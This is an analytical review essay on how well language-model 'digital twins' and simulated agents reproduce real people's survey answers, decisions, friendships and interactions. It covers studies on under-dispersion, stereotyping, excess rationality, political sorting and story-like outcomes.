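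Peng and colleagues built their twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset whose participants had spent an average of 145 minutes answering more than 500 questions. Over half the questions were about personality, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, pricing and well-known experiments on judgement. The researchers put each person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI assistant model. They then invited the same people back for the new studies, and 1,784 took part. Each person's twin answered the same questions.

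They scored accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − |human answer − twin answer| ÷ range of the scale

so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when its human answered 5 scores 0.833. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation across participants between human and twin answers. A correlation is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the humans' and 0 if the two are unrelated.

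| What the model knew about the person | Mean accuracy | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins had an accuracy of 0.748, but random answers score 0.629, because on a scale with fixed ends a guess can't be far from most people's answers. The full twins covered about a third of the distance between 0.629 and a perfect score, and a model given no information about the people covered more than a quarter. The difference of 0.002 between full and demographic twins could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

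The correlations are more encouraging, but still low. For full twins, the correlation was positive in 157 of the 164 outcomes, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. Some of the correlation also comes from how the questions were worded. Participants in many studies saw different versions of a question, so a model that responds to the wording will track their answers a little without knowing who they are. This is how a model with no personal information reached 0.080.

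The twins' average answers also differed from the humans', by 0.352 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking ten randomly chosen people. The twins were consistently more trusting of other people than their originals were, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and less opposed to hiring by algorithm. They also tended to answer too rationally.

Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The last two results may arise because the twins' answers stay near the middle of the scale, where moderate people's answers are likely to be. This doesn't obviously explain the results for education and income, which Ratto also found.

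Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a standard prediction program, on some real people's answers to the new questions and had it predict everyone else's. Even with 650 people to learn from and all 500 earlier answers for each, its correlation stayed below 0.29. It needed about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, though only about 75 to match their accuracy. This is the study's best evidence for the twins, which had no answers to the new questions. XGBoost's low correlation also suggests that the 500 answers contain rather little information about how someone will respond to something new, whatever program is used.

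Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini up to Gemini 3 Pro, and a GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the Twin-2K-500 data. None did better than the original GPT-4.1 with its random word choice switched off, which had an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

### Ranking people without matching them

Peng and colleagues use an example to explain why 500 answers improved the correlation by a third but the accuracy hardly at all. Two people of similar demographics rate how little control they feel over their lives, and one answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, so each is wrong by 1. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which are also each wrong by 1 but are in the right order.

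Correlation is unaffected by a constant shift or by stretching or squeezing the scale, but both reduce accuracy. One of the real outcomes, also about lack of control, came close to this pattern. Its correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic twins to 0.555 with full twins, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Twins like these would be somewhat useful for finding the people who feel least in control, but poor at estimating how any one of them feels.

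Accuracy and variety can also conflict. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant in 140 of them. Peng and colleagues treat this under-dispersion as a distortion, which it is for anyone who wants a realistic population. But a forecaster who knows little about a person should guess close to the average, so accurate guesses vary less than the people they are about.

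The size of the conflict is easy to work out. Take a question on which people's answers have a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the information about each person allows a correlation r with the true answer. The best guesses then have a standard deviation of only r. Their average squared error is

1 − r²

which for r = 0.2 is 0.96. Now suppose the simulated people have the right average and the same correlation but vary as much as real people do. The average squared error becomes

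2(1 − r)

or 1.6. The sample as a whole looks far more human, and each individual prediction is considerably worse. Only a simulation that predicted everyone perfectly could have both. GPT-4.1's results with random word choice switched off fit this trade-off, since both accuracy and correlation went up.

Whether under-dispersion matters depends on the purpose. A company deciding which customers to call wants the best guess about each of them. A pollster who wants to know how many people hold an extreme view needs the full spread, and a sample of best guesses will contain almost nobody at the extremes. An agent society probably needs the full spread too, because unusual people may start things that average people don't.

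Some of the missing variety comes from how researchers collect the answers. NIM's *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* compared two ways of getting brand ratings from twins. In one, the twin picked a number. In the other, called semantic similarity rating, the twin answered in words, and a program turned the answer into a number by comparing it with sample statements for each point on the scale. The second method gave more varied ratings, but they still varied less than real people's and were still too favourable to the brands.

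### Do twins fall back on demographics?

Peng and colleagues conclude that twins rely heavily on demographics and make too little use of everything else in the prompt. Besides the nearly equal accuracy scores, they cite the average distances between answers, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. A full twin's answers were closer to those of the matching demographic twin (0.132) than to those of a model with no personal information (0.175) or the actual human (0.252).

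This is weaker evidence than it appears. The distance of 0.252 is 1 minus the accuracy score of 0.748, and the same subtraction puts demographic twins 0.254 from the humans and a model with no information 0.266 from them. All three sets of answers come from GPT-4.1 and share any tendencies it has, such as avoiding the ends of a scale or giving answers that are too trusting of people. Any two sets would therefore tend to be closer to each other than to any human's answers, even if neither relied on stereotypes.

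The comparison between 0.132 and 0.175 avoids that problem, because all the answers in it come from the same model. But consider what it measures. Write the answers as

answer with no information = c

answer of demographic twin = c + d

answer of full twin = c + d + e

where c is the model's usual answer, d is the change due to demographics and e is the change due to the other answers. The full twin is at a distance |e| from the demographic twin and |d + e| from the model with no information. If d and e are unrelated, the second distance will on average be larger whenever demographics have any effect at all. That remains true if d is exactly the real difference between the groups. The ordering is what we should expect from a twin that uses demographics correctly, as well as from one that stereotypes.

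The sizes are slight evidence for the opposite. If unrelated changes combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, d is about √(0.175² − 0.132²), or 0.115, a little less than the 0.132 for e. By this rough estimate, the personal answers moved the twins about as much as demographics did. Some of that movement must be random variation in the model's output, and the nearly unchanged accuracy implies that much of it went in the wrong direction. But the distances are at least as consistent with the twins using the personal answers badly as with the twins ignoring them.

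Scimex's news release on the *Science Advances* study, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, describes the stereotyping as answering like an average "woman" instead of an individual woman. This would make the simulated women too alike, but if the averages for women and men are right, the simulated gap between them will match the real one. To show that twins stereotype in the stronger sense, by exaggerating that gap, one would have to check whether simulated women and men differ more than the real participants do. One could also delete the 14 demographic facts from the full prompt, or swap them with another person's, and see how much the answers change.

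### Speaking as a member and describing one

A prompt such as "You are a Republican" doesn't specify whether the model should write as Republicans write or as other people write about them. There is some reason to expect the latter. People rarely state their group when they talk to fellow members, so a passage that names a group will often come from an outsider, or from a member explaining the group to outsiders. In the earlier formula, the label raises the weight on writing about the group. Using a name or a home town instead might shift some weight to writing by its members, although names carry stereotypes too. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), whom Peng and colleagues cite for both sameness and stereotyping in simulated groups, warn that models that replace human participants can misportray and flatten identity groups.

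Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, compared answering as a member of a group with predicting what members would answer. They used four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, because these have no established meaning for any group. Three hundred people each looked at four of the images and listed three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. Other participants, 300 for each of five pairs of groups, predicted what members of both groups would list. The models GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision did both tasks, playing a member of the group in the first and predicting the group's answers in the second.

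To measure how different two groups' answers were, Zhao and colleagues had a model guess from the words alone which group they belonged to. A score of 50% is chance. These are the percentages of correct guesses by GPT-4o mini:

| Who answered, and how | Republican or Democrat | Man or woman | Extrovert or introvert | City or country person | Morning or night person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, for themselves | 49.3 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
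| People, predicting | 65.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, in role | 50.5 | 50.9 | 77.3 | 55.6 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, predicting | 90.4 | 84.9 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 97.0 |
| Llama, in role | 64.0 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama, predicting | 79.3 | 90.4 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 85.7 |

People exaggerated in their predictions, and the models exaggerated more. According to Zhao and colleagues, people's predictions amplified weak tendencies in the real answers, whereas the models' predictions had little to do with what group members had actually listed, a pattern they call stereotype hallucination.

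The rows for models in role matter more for silicon samples, and they are less alarming. Asked what a Republican would see in an inkblot, these models gave a caricature, but when GPT-4o mini played Republicans and Democrats, its answers were as hard to tell apart as real ones. It did exaggerate the difference between extroverts and introverts, and Llama exaggerated several others. The more consistent fault was that both models gave less varied answers than people did, whether in role or predicting, and at every setting for randomness.

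There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Both models are small and old. The instructions for the prediction task falsely stated that research had found differences between the groups, which must have encouraged both people and models to exaggerate. The scores also depend on which model does the guessing. When Llama did it, GPT-4o mini's predictions for men and women scored 71.0%, not far above the 63.8% for people's predictions. More fundamentally, a language model asked to identify Republicans will base its guesses on what it predicts Republicans would write. If real Republicans and Democrats saw different things in the inkblots, but in ways no one would guess, this method could miss the difference. A classifier trained on the human answers would be a fairer test.

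Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini one person's answers to three images and asked for that person's answers to a fourth. The model's answers varied more than when it was given only a role, but still less than real people's. The abstract presents this as evidence that stereotypes persist even when a model learns from real participants. However, the test covered only direct answers, in which the model still lacked variety but correctly showed hardly any difference between groups.

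The study suggests that more favourable results, such as GPT-3's success with partisan views of pandemic policy, have limits. Zhao and colleagues argue that models do well where a society has settled what each group is supposed to think, because people then tend to give the expected answers, which also appear in the training text. By that reasoning, simulated Republicans should be most convincing on taxes and least convincing on subjects where no party has taken a position yet. The larger THESEUS errors on newer and less prominent questions fit this explanation, though those questions also differed in other ways.

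### Why interview-based twins score higher

Park, Zou and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews, reached a much more favourable conclusion. Their early results included a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is the twins' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers when they retake the survey. This adjustment is fair, because a twin shouldn't be expected to predict people's answers better than they do themselves, but it makes every score look higher.

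In the first validation of Twin-2K-500, for example, on questions held back from the original survey, the twins had an accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. In the later studies by Peng and colleagues, twins from the same dataset were no less accurate, at 74.8%. The two results sound so different mainly because the later paper reported what a model with no personal information would score. If people were equally consistent on the new questions, even random answers would have a relative accuracy of about 77%.

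The two teams also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and asked whether the twins of people with high answers also gave high answers. Park, Zou and colleagues took one person at a time and asked whether the twin gave high answers to the same questions as the person did. The second kind of correlation can be very high even if the twin's answers reflect only which statements are popular, and nothing about the individual. Suppose one person answers four questions with 7, 6, 2 and 1, and another answers 6, 7, 1 and 2. A twin that gives the average answers, 6.5, 6.5, 1.5 and 1.5, for both people has a correlation of 0.98 with each of them.

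The material also differs. A long interview may already contain the answer to a survey question about religion or family, in which case the twin only has to find it. Peng and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check how much the interviews and the test questions overlap, because the data are not public. They also warn that well-known surveys and experiments may appear in the training text, whereas most of their own questions were new.

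Even so, interviews may well provide a model with more information about a person than 279 personality items do. In two hours of talk, people mention things that questionnaires don't cover, and they use their own words, which are closer to the material that language models learned from. The two studies can't show whether interviews work better, because they differ in the people, the questions and the scoring as well as in the source of the twins.

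## Do simulated people behave as people do, or as people believe others do?

A simulation could portray every group fairly and still be wrong about people in general. People have beliefs about how others spend money, choose friends and react to danger, and some of these beliefs are mistaken, such as the belief that disasters usually lead to looting. The training text is full of such beliefs because people often write about why others do what they do. If models learn from them, we should expect simulated people to behave as people are commonly believed to behave, even where real people behave differently.

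Most studies can't test whether simulated people behave as people believe others do, because they compare simulations only with what people did. A mismatch shows that the simulation is wrong, but not whether its errors match the ones people make about each other. To find that out, researchers must also ask people how they expect others to behave. The most useful evidence so far concerns how rational people are and how deeply politics divides them.

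### Choosing between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with people's actual choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The models had to predict what a participant would choose in each of 9,831 problems, all of which had been answered by at least 15 people. Under the simplest theory of rational choice, people should take the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

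When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule. The correlation for real people, measured by the share who chose each gamble, was 0.48. GPT-4o gave a single all-or-nothing answer to each problem, so 0.94 means that it predicted the higher-value gamble about 97% of the time. When told to make the choices itself, it followed the rule almost as closely (0.90).

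Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' answers were erratic. GPT-4o's correlation with the rational rule fell to 0.28. GPT-4 Turbo's answers looked like a blend of two strategies, one that weighed the probabilities correctly and one that ignored them. Neither way of prompting predicted people's real choices well, and the highest correlation was 0.64.

In another experiment, the models had to infer preferences from choices. Someone who takes one candy when they could have had two others presumably likes it more than someone who had no alternative. In 2017, Alan Jern and colleagues had people rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular candy. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with a theory that treats the chooser as rational, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. When electric shocks replaced the candies, people's rankings fit the theory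 less well, and GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the theory (0.74).

Liu and colleagues conclude that models share people's expectation that others will act rationally. The candy result only weakly supports this, because the puzzle has something close to a correct answer, which a competent reasoner could find without any general belief about how rational people are. The shock result is better evidence, because the model partly shared people's departures from the theory.

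Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked people to predict other people's gambles, but they cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich that did. Its participants correctly predicted when others would seek or avoid risk, but underestimated how strongly. People's predictions therefore fall between real choices and the expected-value rule, whereas GPT-4o's almost match the rule. If GPT-4o took from people the belief that others follow the rule more closely than they do, it also exaggerated that belief, much as models exaggerated party differences in the inkblot study.

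### Twins that know too much

Digital twins show a similar pattern. Peng and colleagues built twins from 500 survey answers and found that, unlike the people they simulated, the twins tended to have perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers. The twins also showed neither the attraction effect, in which a product sells better when a clearly worse version of it is added to the options, nor the compromise effect, in which a product sells better when it is the middle option.

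The default effect is people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins didn't show it in a new experiment but showed it strongly in a classic one, probably because the training text includes descriptions of the classic result.

Well-known biases don't always appear in simulated people, however. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used six models to build twins from the same public dataset and looked for 16 well-known effects in judgement and decision-making. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of them, and the other models reproduced 5 to 7. In one task, people estimate how many countries Africa has after seeing an arbitrary number, which usually pulls their estimates towards it. Twins built on three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 92% of the time.

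In a guessing task where one outcome is likelier than the other, the best strategy is to bet on the likelier one every time. All the models did this, compared with 30% of people. Another scenario uses a decision about a vaccine to test omission bias, a preference for harm from inaction over harm from action. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. Refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% among the five models for which Zhang and Ma give a figure.

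Zhang and Ma call this pattern "normative rationality", but the term doesn't fit every result. People tend to persist with something they have already paid for, though a rational person would ignore that payment. In five of the six models, having already paid made simulated people less likely to persist, which matches neither human behavior nor rational choice. The vaccine result may also have a simpler cause, since later training could easily make a model reluctant to refuse vaccines in any role.

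### Simulated markets

In a market, a sensible choice depends on what the other traders will do. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, repeated a classic experiment in which people trade a stock for 30 rounds. Each share pays a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 per round with equal probability, cash earns 5% interest, and at the end every share converts into 14 units of cash. The share is worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend equals the interest on 14 units of cash:

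0.70 ÷ 0.05 = 14

Anyone who pays more than 14 will lose money unless another trader later pays too much as well. In 19 markets of real people, prices formed large bubbles, and the average price was typically about 21 units away from 14. In markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the typical distance was less than 1. For GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 it was 4 or 5, and Grok-2's prices rose and crashed somewhat as prices in human markets do. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14, which is irrational, and the human markets never fell that far below it.

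Each model's prompt gave maximising earnings as the top priority and included a warning about paying more than 14 near the end. People received parallel instructions, so the wording alone can't explain the difference, but a model trained to follow instructions may apply such a warning more consistently than a student does. The prompt also made the model a subject in an experiment without describing any particular person, so the result is better evidence of how these models trade than of how they would portray, say, a nervous retiree.

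Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a different market, taken from an experiment that Cars Hommes and colleagues published in 2008. Six traders forecast the next period's price, and their forecasts set the current one:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and the interest rate is 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60 and everyone is right. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, and a trader who insists on 60 earns nothing, because a forecast that misses by more than 7 earns no money. High expectations can therefore sustain a high price for some time, although the dividends justify only 60.

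Bubbles formed in five of the six human markets. Of the 15 models, five produced bubbles, three kept prices at or very near 60, and seven did neither. Saxena and colleagues found that models of middling ability were most likely to produce bubbles. Weaker models didn't project price rises far enough ahead, and the strongest worked out the value of 60. Qwen3-14B came closest to people, though its bubbles formed in fewer than half as many periods and took longer to burst. It produced no bubbles when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off, so reasoning can also make a simulation less rational in the economist's sense.

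The models that stayed at 60 could also join a bubble. When Saxena and colleagues put one copy of GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast 60 and then switched to following the trend. So when these models forecast 60 among copies of themselves, they were correctly predicting what the others would do. Those markets were unrealistic partly because every trader was the same careful reasoner. When each of the six traders ran on a different model, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves.

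### Belief, theory or competence?

This excessive rationality may come from popular belief or from economics textbooks, which have long described people who weigh every option and choose the best. Or it may instead arise because a capable model works out the right answer and cannot simulate someone who wouldn't.

Competence best explains the answers about the number of African countries, because no one, including economists, assumes that everyone knows it. Competence also fits the results on gambles, where GPT-4o's correlation with the expected-value rule rose from 0.28 to 0.94 when it reasoned step by step. If the model had simply absorbed a belief that people are rational, we would expect its quick answers to reflect that belief too. Stronger models also followed the rule more closely. When reasoning, the small version of Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.57 and the large version 0.80.

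Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a related split in a broad set of experiments on economic decisions. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more like people's in tasks about preferences, but often became rational in tasks about beliefs. This split is to be expected if the models are becoming more competent, because questions about probability, unlike questions about taste, have correct answers.

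Gambles fall somewhere between the two, since accepting less money on average to avoid risk is a matter of taste. Studies of how models respond to gambles disagree. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains without explicit instructions, but *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that most models' attitudes to risk were comparable to people's.

However, models can sometimes simulate a less rational chooser. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o predict how monkeys would choose between the same gambles, its predictions became less rational and closer to what real people had chosen. GPT-4o didn't make this adjustment for human participants. This suggests that its predictions about them reflected an assumption that people choose rationally, whether from popular belief or from economics, as well as the model's own ability.

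There is also evidence that models are far from rational when a situation has a familiar meaning. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products, such as two jars of jam. Some prompts gave an indulgent reason for shopping and others a practical one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after an indulgent prompt. Sun and colleagues were testing the theory that people in an indulgent mood care less about price and more about quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes.

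Describing a purchase as a treat raised simulated shoppers' premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised them by only 36%, although similar changes have substantial effects on people. Most people could guess that someone buying a treat will spend more, but fewer would expect a gift card to have a similar effect. A model that had learned popular beliefs would produce the first effect more readily than the second. The attraction and compromise effects, which twins missed, are also unfamiliar to most people. But Sun and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so the gift card might have had a small effect on human shoppers too.

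Competence therefore seems to explain most of the excess knowledge and correct arithmetic. Popular belief may explain which human quirks the simulations reproduce. The influence of economics is the hardest to isolate, because in most of these tasks the textbook answer is also the correct one.

### Friends who all vote alike

Political division is a better test of folk sociology, because neither competence nor economic theory would lead anyone to avoid friends from the other party. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) gave models descriptions of 50 simulated Americans, with each person's gender, age, race or ethnicity, religion and politics. The model played one person at a time and picked friends from a list of the others. In one version, it also received information about the friendships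 formed so far.

The resulting networks resembled real ones in their number of ties and in how often a person's friends were friends with each other. To measure political sorting, Chang and colleagues divided the share of friendships between people of different political affiliations by the share expected if politics made no difference. A ratio of 1 means no sorting and 0 means complete separation. They also calculated an isolation index, the conservative share of conservatives' contacts minus the conservative share of liberals' contacts.

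| Network | Cross-party ratio | Isolation index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, descriptions only | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, descriptions and existing friendships | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Twitter | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| People who discuss politics with each other | – | 0.39 |
| People who trust each other | – | 0.30 |
| Family | – | 0.24 |

The Twitter figures come from users who followed politicians, so they probably overstate sorting among users in general. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also one of the models that showed less sorting, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no cross-party friendships.

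When asked for reasons, GPT-3.5 Turbo cited politics for 86.7% of its choices, religion for 43.0% and race or ethnicity for only 12.1%. Politics remained the strongest influence when the researchers shuffled the other traits so that party was no longer correlated with race or religion. Adding hobbies and interests didn't correct this, because the model invented those too, and listed "social justice" as an interest for 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans.

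Chang and colleagues suspect that polarised text on the internet, and the frequent discussion of polarisation there, are partly the cause. In support of this, the model seemed to understate sorting by race and religion, so it wasn't exaggerating people's preference for others like themselves in general. But later training could produce the same pattern if it discourages models from choosing friends by race but not by party.

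The task itself may also exaggerate sorting by party, because it gives a list of names with a party next to each. People meet most of their friends at school, at work or through other friends, and may not learn how those friends vote until later. Given the same list, real people might also choose along party lines.

*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated friendships with those of the real people being simulated. It used 100 respondents from a US election survey who had said how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five models then chose friends for simulated versions of these respondents.

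Three of the models, including both versions of Llama 3.1, made Democrats and Republicans more separate than the respondents had reported. The larger Llama gave people too many friends from their own party and too few from the other, each by more than one point on the scale. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B instead gave nearly everyone, even Republicans, too few Republican friends. A general belief that politics divides people can't explain that error.

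Some of the extra separation probably comes from the scoring. Tonin and colleagues divided the simulated shares into five equal bands, so someone with 15% Republican friends counted as having none, and someone with 85% counted as having only Republican friends. Survey respondents like these would more likely answer 2 or 4 on the five-point scale. The conversion therefore exaggerates both ends, though it could hardly produce errors of more than a point. The comparison also sets friends whom a model chose against a combined group of friends and relatives, whom people don't choose.

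Neither study asked people how divided they think friendships are. The inkblot study by Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg collected Republicans' and Democrats' real answers, people's predictions of those answers, and answers from models playing party members, though inkblots have no political content. The two parties' real answers were hard to tell apart, but people expected them to differ. Llama's simulated answers differed by party about as much as people expected, while GPT-4o mini's differed as little as the real ones. The folk-sociology hypothesis therefore fits Llama's answers but not GPT-4o mini's.

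### Separating belief from behaviour

A decisive test needs three measurements on the same question: what people do (B), what people expect others to do (F, for folk belief) and what simulated people do (M). Where the question has a correct answer, the test also needs the choice of a perfect reasoner (N). Across many questions, researchers could then estimate the weights a and b in

M − B = a(F − B) + b(N − B)

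If simulated people follow popular belief, a will be close to 1 and b close to 0. If they follow the correct answer, a will be close to 0 and b close to 1. If both are close to 0, the simulation follows behaviour. A value of a above 1 would mean that the simulation exaggerates what people believe.

The choice of questions matters as much as their number. The percentages in this table are invented.

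| | Real people | What people expect of others | Perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the gamble with the higher expected value | 60 | 70 | 100 |
| Say that a fair coin is no likelier to land heads after five tails | 70 | 50 | 100 |

For the gamble, popular belief and perfect reasoning both raise the simulated figure above 60, so a result of 80 could come from an exaggerated belief in human rationality or from a model that sometimes calculates and sometimes doesn't. For the coin, they move the figure in opposite directions, so 50 would suggest popular belief and a figure near 100 would suggest perfect reasoning.

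Peng and colleagues collected something close to these measurements for five of their experiments. They asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to forecast the results for people and for twins. The real effects on people fell within the 95% confidence interval of the forecasts in all five experiments. This accuracy makes the experiments less useful here, because when F is close to B, a simulation that follows belief looks the same as one that follows behaviour. Experts may also lack the mistaken beliefs that are common in the training text, so a test should ask ordinary people too.

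To study friendships, researchers could ask the same participants to report who their friends are, choose friends from the list that Chang and colleagues gave their models, and predict whom other people would choose from it. If participants' own choices from the list followed party as strictly as the models' did, much of the models' overstated sorting by party would be due to the list.

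## Do simulated events follow the conventions of stories?

The experiments described so far mostly concerned single answers or choices. When simulated people interact over time, the sequence of events can be unrealistic even if each event is plausible. For example, a quarrel between neighbours might end in a party, but a town where every quarrel ended that way would resemble a story more than a real town.

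For testing, a story convention is a pattern of events that is more common in narratives than in records of real events. Candidates include quarrels that end in reconciliation, problems that someone solves, details that matter later, and conflicts that build to a climax. Suppose that haggling over a used chair ends in a sale in 90% of written scenes and 50% of real attempts (both numbers are invented). A simulation in which 88% of attempts end in a sale follows the convention, while a rate of 52% would be close to that of real attempts.

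For most simulated events, nobody has a real-world figure to compare with the simulated one. There is therefore less evidence on story conventions than on stereotypes, where researchers can compare simulated answers with a real survey. Story conventions also conflict. Reconciliations and wars are both common in stories, so anyone who picks the convention after seeing the result can call almost any simulation story-like. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to specify in advance which pattern they expect.

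### What models write when asked for a story

The patterns are easiest to see when the task is to write fiction. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Each prompt asked for a 1,500-word "potential" story of a given nationality, such as American, Norwegian or Angolan.

In the typical American story, a woman returns from the city to her small home town and learns that people are leaving or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event that revives the town, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian stories, a village girl often meets forest spirits who warn her of a threat to nature, and she too organises the community. In a story for Ghana, young people have forgotten their traditions because of smartphones and the lure of the city, so the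 protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Some Indian protagonists want to leave their village to get an education, but many come back. Romance hardly appears in the collection, and real conflicts appear only in sanitised form.

The request for a national story probably made the model more likely to write about heritage, but it doesn't explain why a community event so often saves that heritage.

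In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's plots with human ones. They collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of recent, lesser-known films. GPT-4 then wrote a synopsis for each film from the genre and a disguised version of the title and opening situation. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis classified the plots in a sample of 440 synopses.

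| How the main character's fortunes change | Human plots (%) | GPT-4 plots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Gradual fall | 14.6 | 1.3 |
| Fall, rise and final fall | 9.3 | 1.7 |

In more than half of GPT-4's plots, a character gets into trouble and then out of it, which was also the most common plot shape among the films. GPT-4 placed the major setback and the climax earlier than human writers did. Its stories were also less tense, especially in the second half.

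Models also reuse plot elements. *Echoes in AI* (2025) found that stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 consist largely of elements that recur when the model writes the story again, and that LLaMA-3's elements also appear in GPT-4's versions. Human stories often contained elements that the models rarely or never produced. A more worrying example for social science is a study of stories about noncitizens, described in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*. ChatGPT and Gemini tended to write a hero's journey towards economic assimilation and wrote little about trauma or irregular migration status. A researcher who asked for simulated life histories of migrants might get the same plot.

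Models may not simply inherit their plots from human writers. The human films were tenser than GPT-4's stories and far more likely to end badly, so a model that copied them would produce more disasters. Tian and colleagues suggest that later training may push models towards positive stories. We should expect trouble that builds to a climax if simulations follow human fiction, but early and easy solutions if they follow the stories that assistant models write.

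### One author or two speakers

*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that narrative conventions, such as conflict that ends in insight, influence what models write even when nobody has asked for a story. Simulated conversations offer a way to check this. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that simulated group discussions were idealised, emotionally positive and free of conflict. The models also favoured prestigious social roles for their characters, probably because books mention such roles more often.

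Some of this harmony depends on how the conversation is generated. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of generating conversations between characters with private goals and secrets. In the scripted version, one model was given all the information about both characters and wrote the whole exchange. In the second version, two separate agents, both copies of the same model, took turns speaking, and each was given only its own character's information. In the third, the separate agents could also see each other's goals and secrets, and the paper calls them "mind readers". Each version was used to generate 450 conversations with GPT-3.5 and another 450 with Mixtral-8x7B, and GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals.

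Scripted characters achieved their goals much more often than separate agents did, and two of the tasks help explain why. In one, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and try to find a friend they share. On average, the shared name first came up 13% of the way through the scripted conversations, but 39% of the way through those between separate agents. In one script, a guest says he came to meet new people and immediately asks whether the other man knows Jacob, the mutual friend.

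That the author could see both lists is a simpler explanation for this than a story convention in which the first name mentioned is the one that matters. If each guest had ten friends and they shared one, a guest who named his own friends in random order would need 5.5 names on average to reach the shared friend, while an author who knows both lists needs only one. The mind readers did about as well as the scripted characters, which supports this explanation.

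In the other task, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The scripted conversations ended in a deal 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents. The mind readers still did significantly worse than the scripted characters, so knowledge wasn't enough to close the gap here. Separate agents tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely. An author who writes both parts can have both sides give way, and a written scene about a sale may seem unfinished if nothing is sold. Agreeableness from later training can't explain the difference by itself, since the separate agents ran on the same models.

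Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,252 scripted conversations and ran it as separate agents again. The agents now reached a deal 93% of the time. They barely improved in the party task, because the model had learned to name a friend confidently without evidence that the name was right. In one conversation, an agent named Chris, who loves mountain biking, and when that failed, it named Demetrius.

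This experiment is the best evidence here that a plot pattern can pass from text into a simulation. The training conversations nearly always ended in agreement, and so did those of the agents trained on them, although nobody had told the agents to agree and they couldn't see each other's goals. But brief extra training on uniform material has a more concentrated effect than the original training on varied text, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this transfer normally happens.

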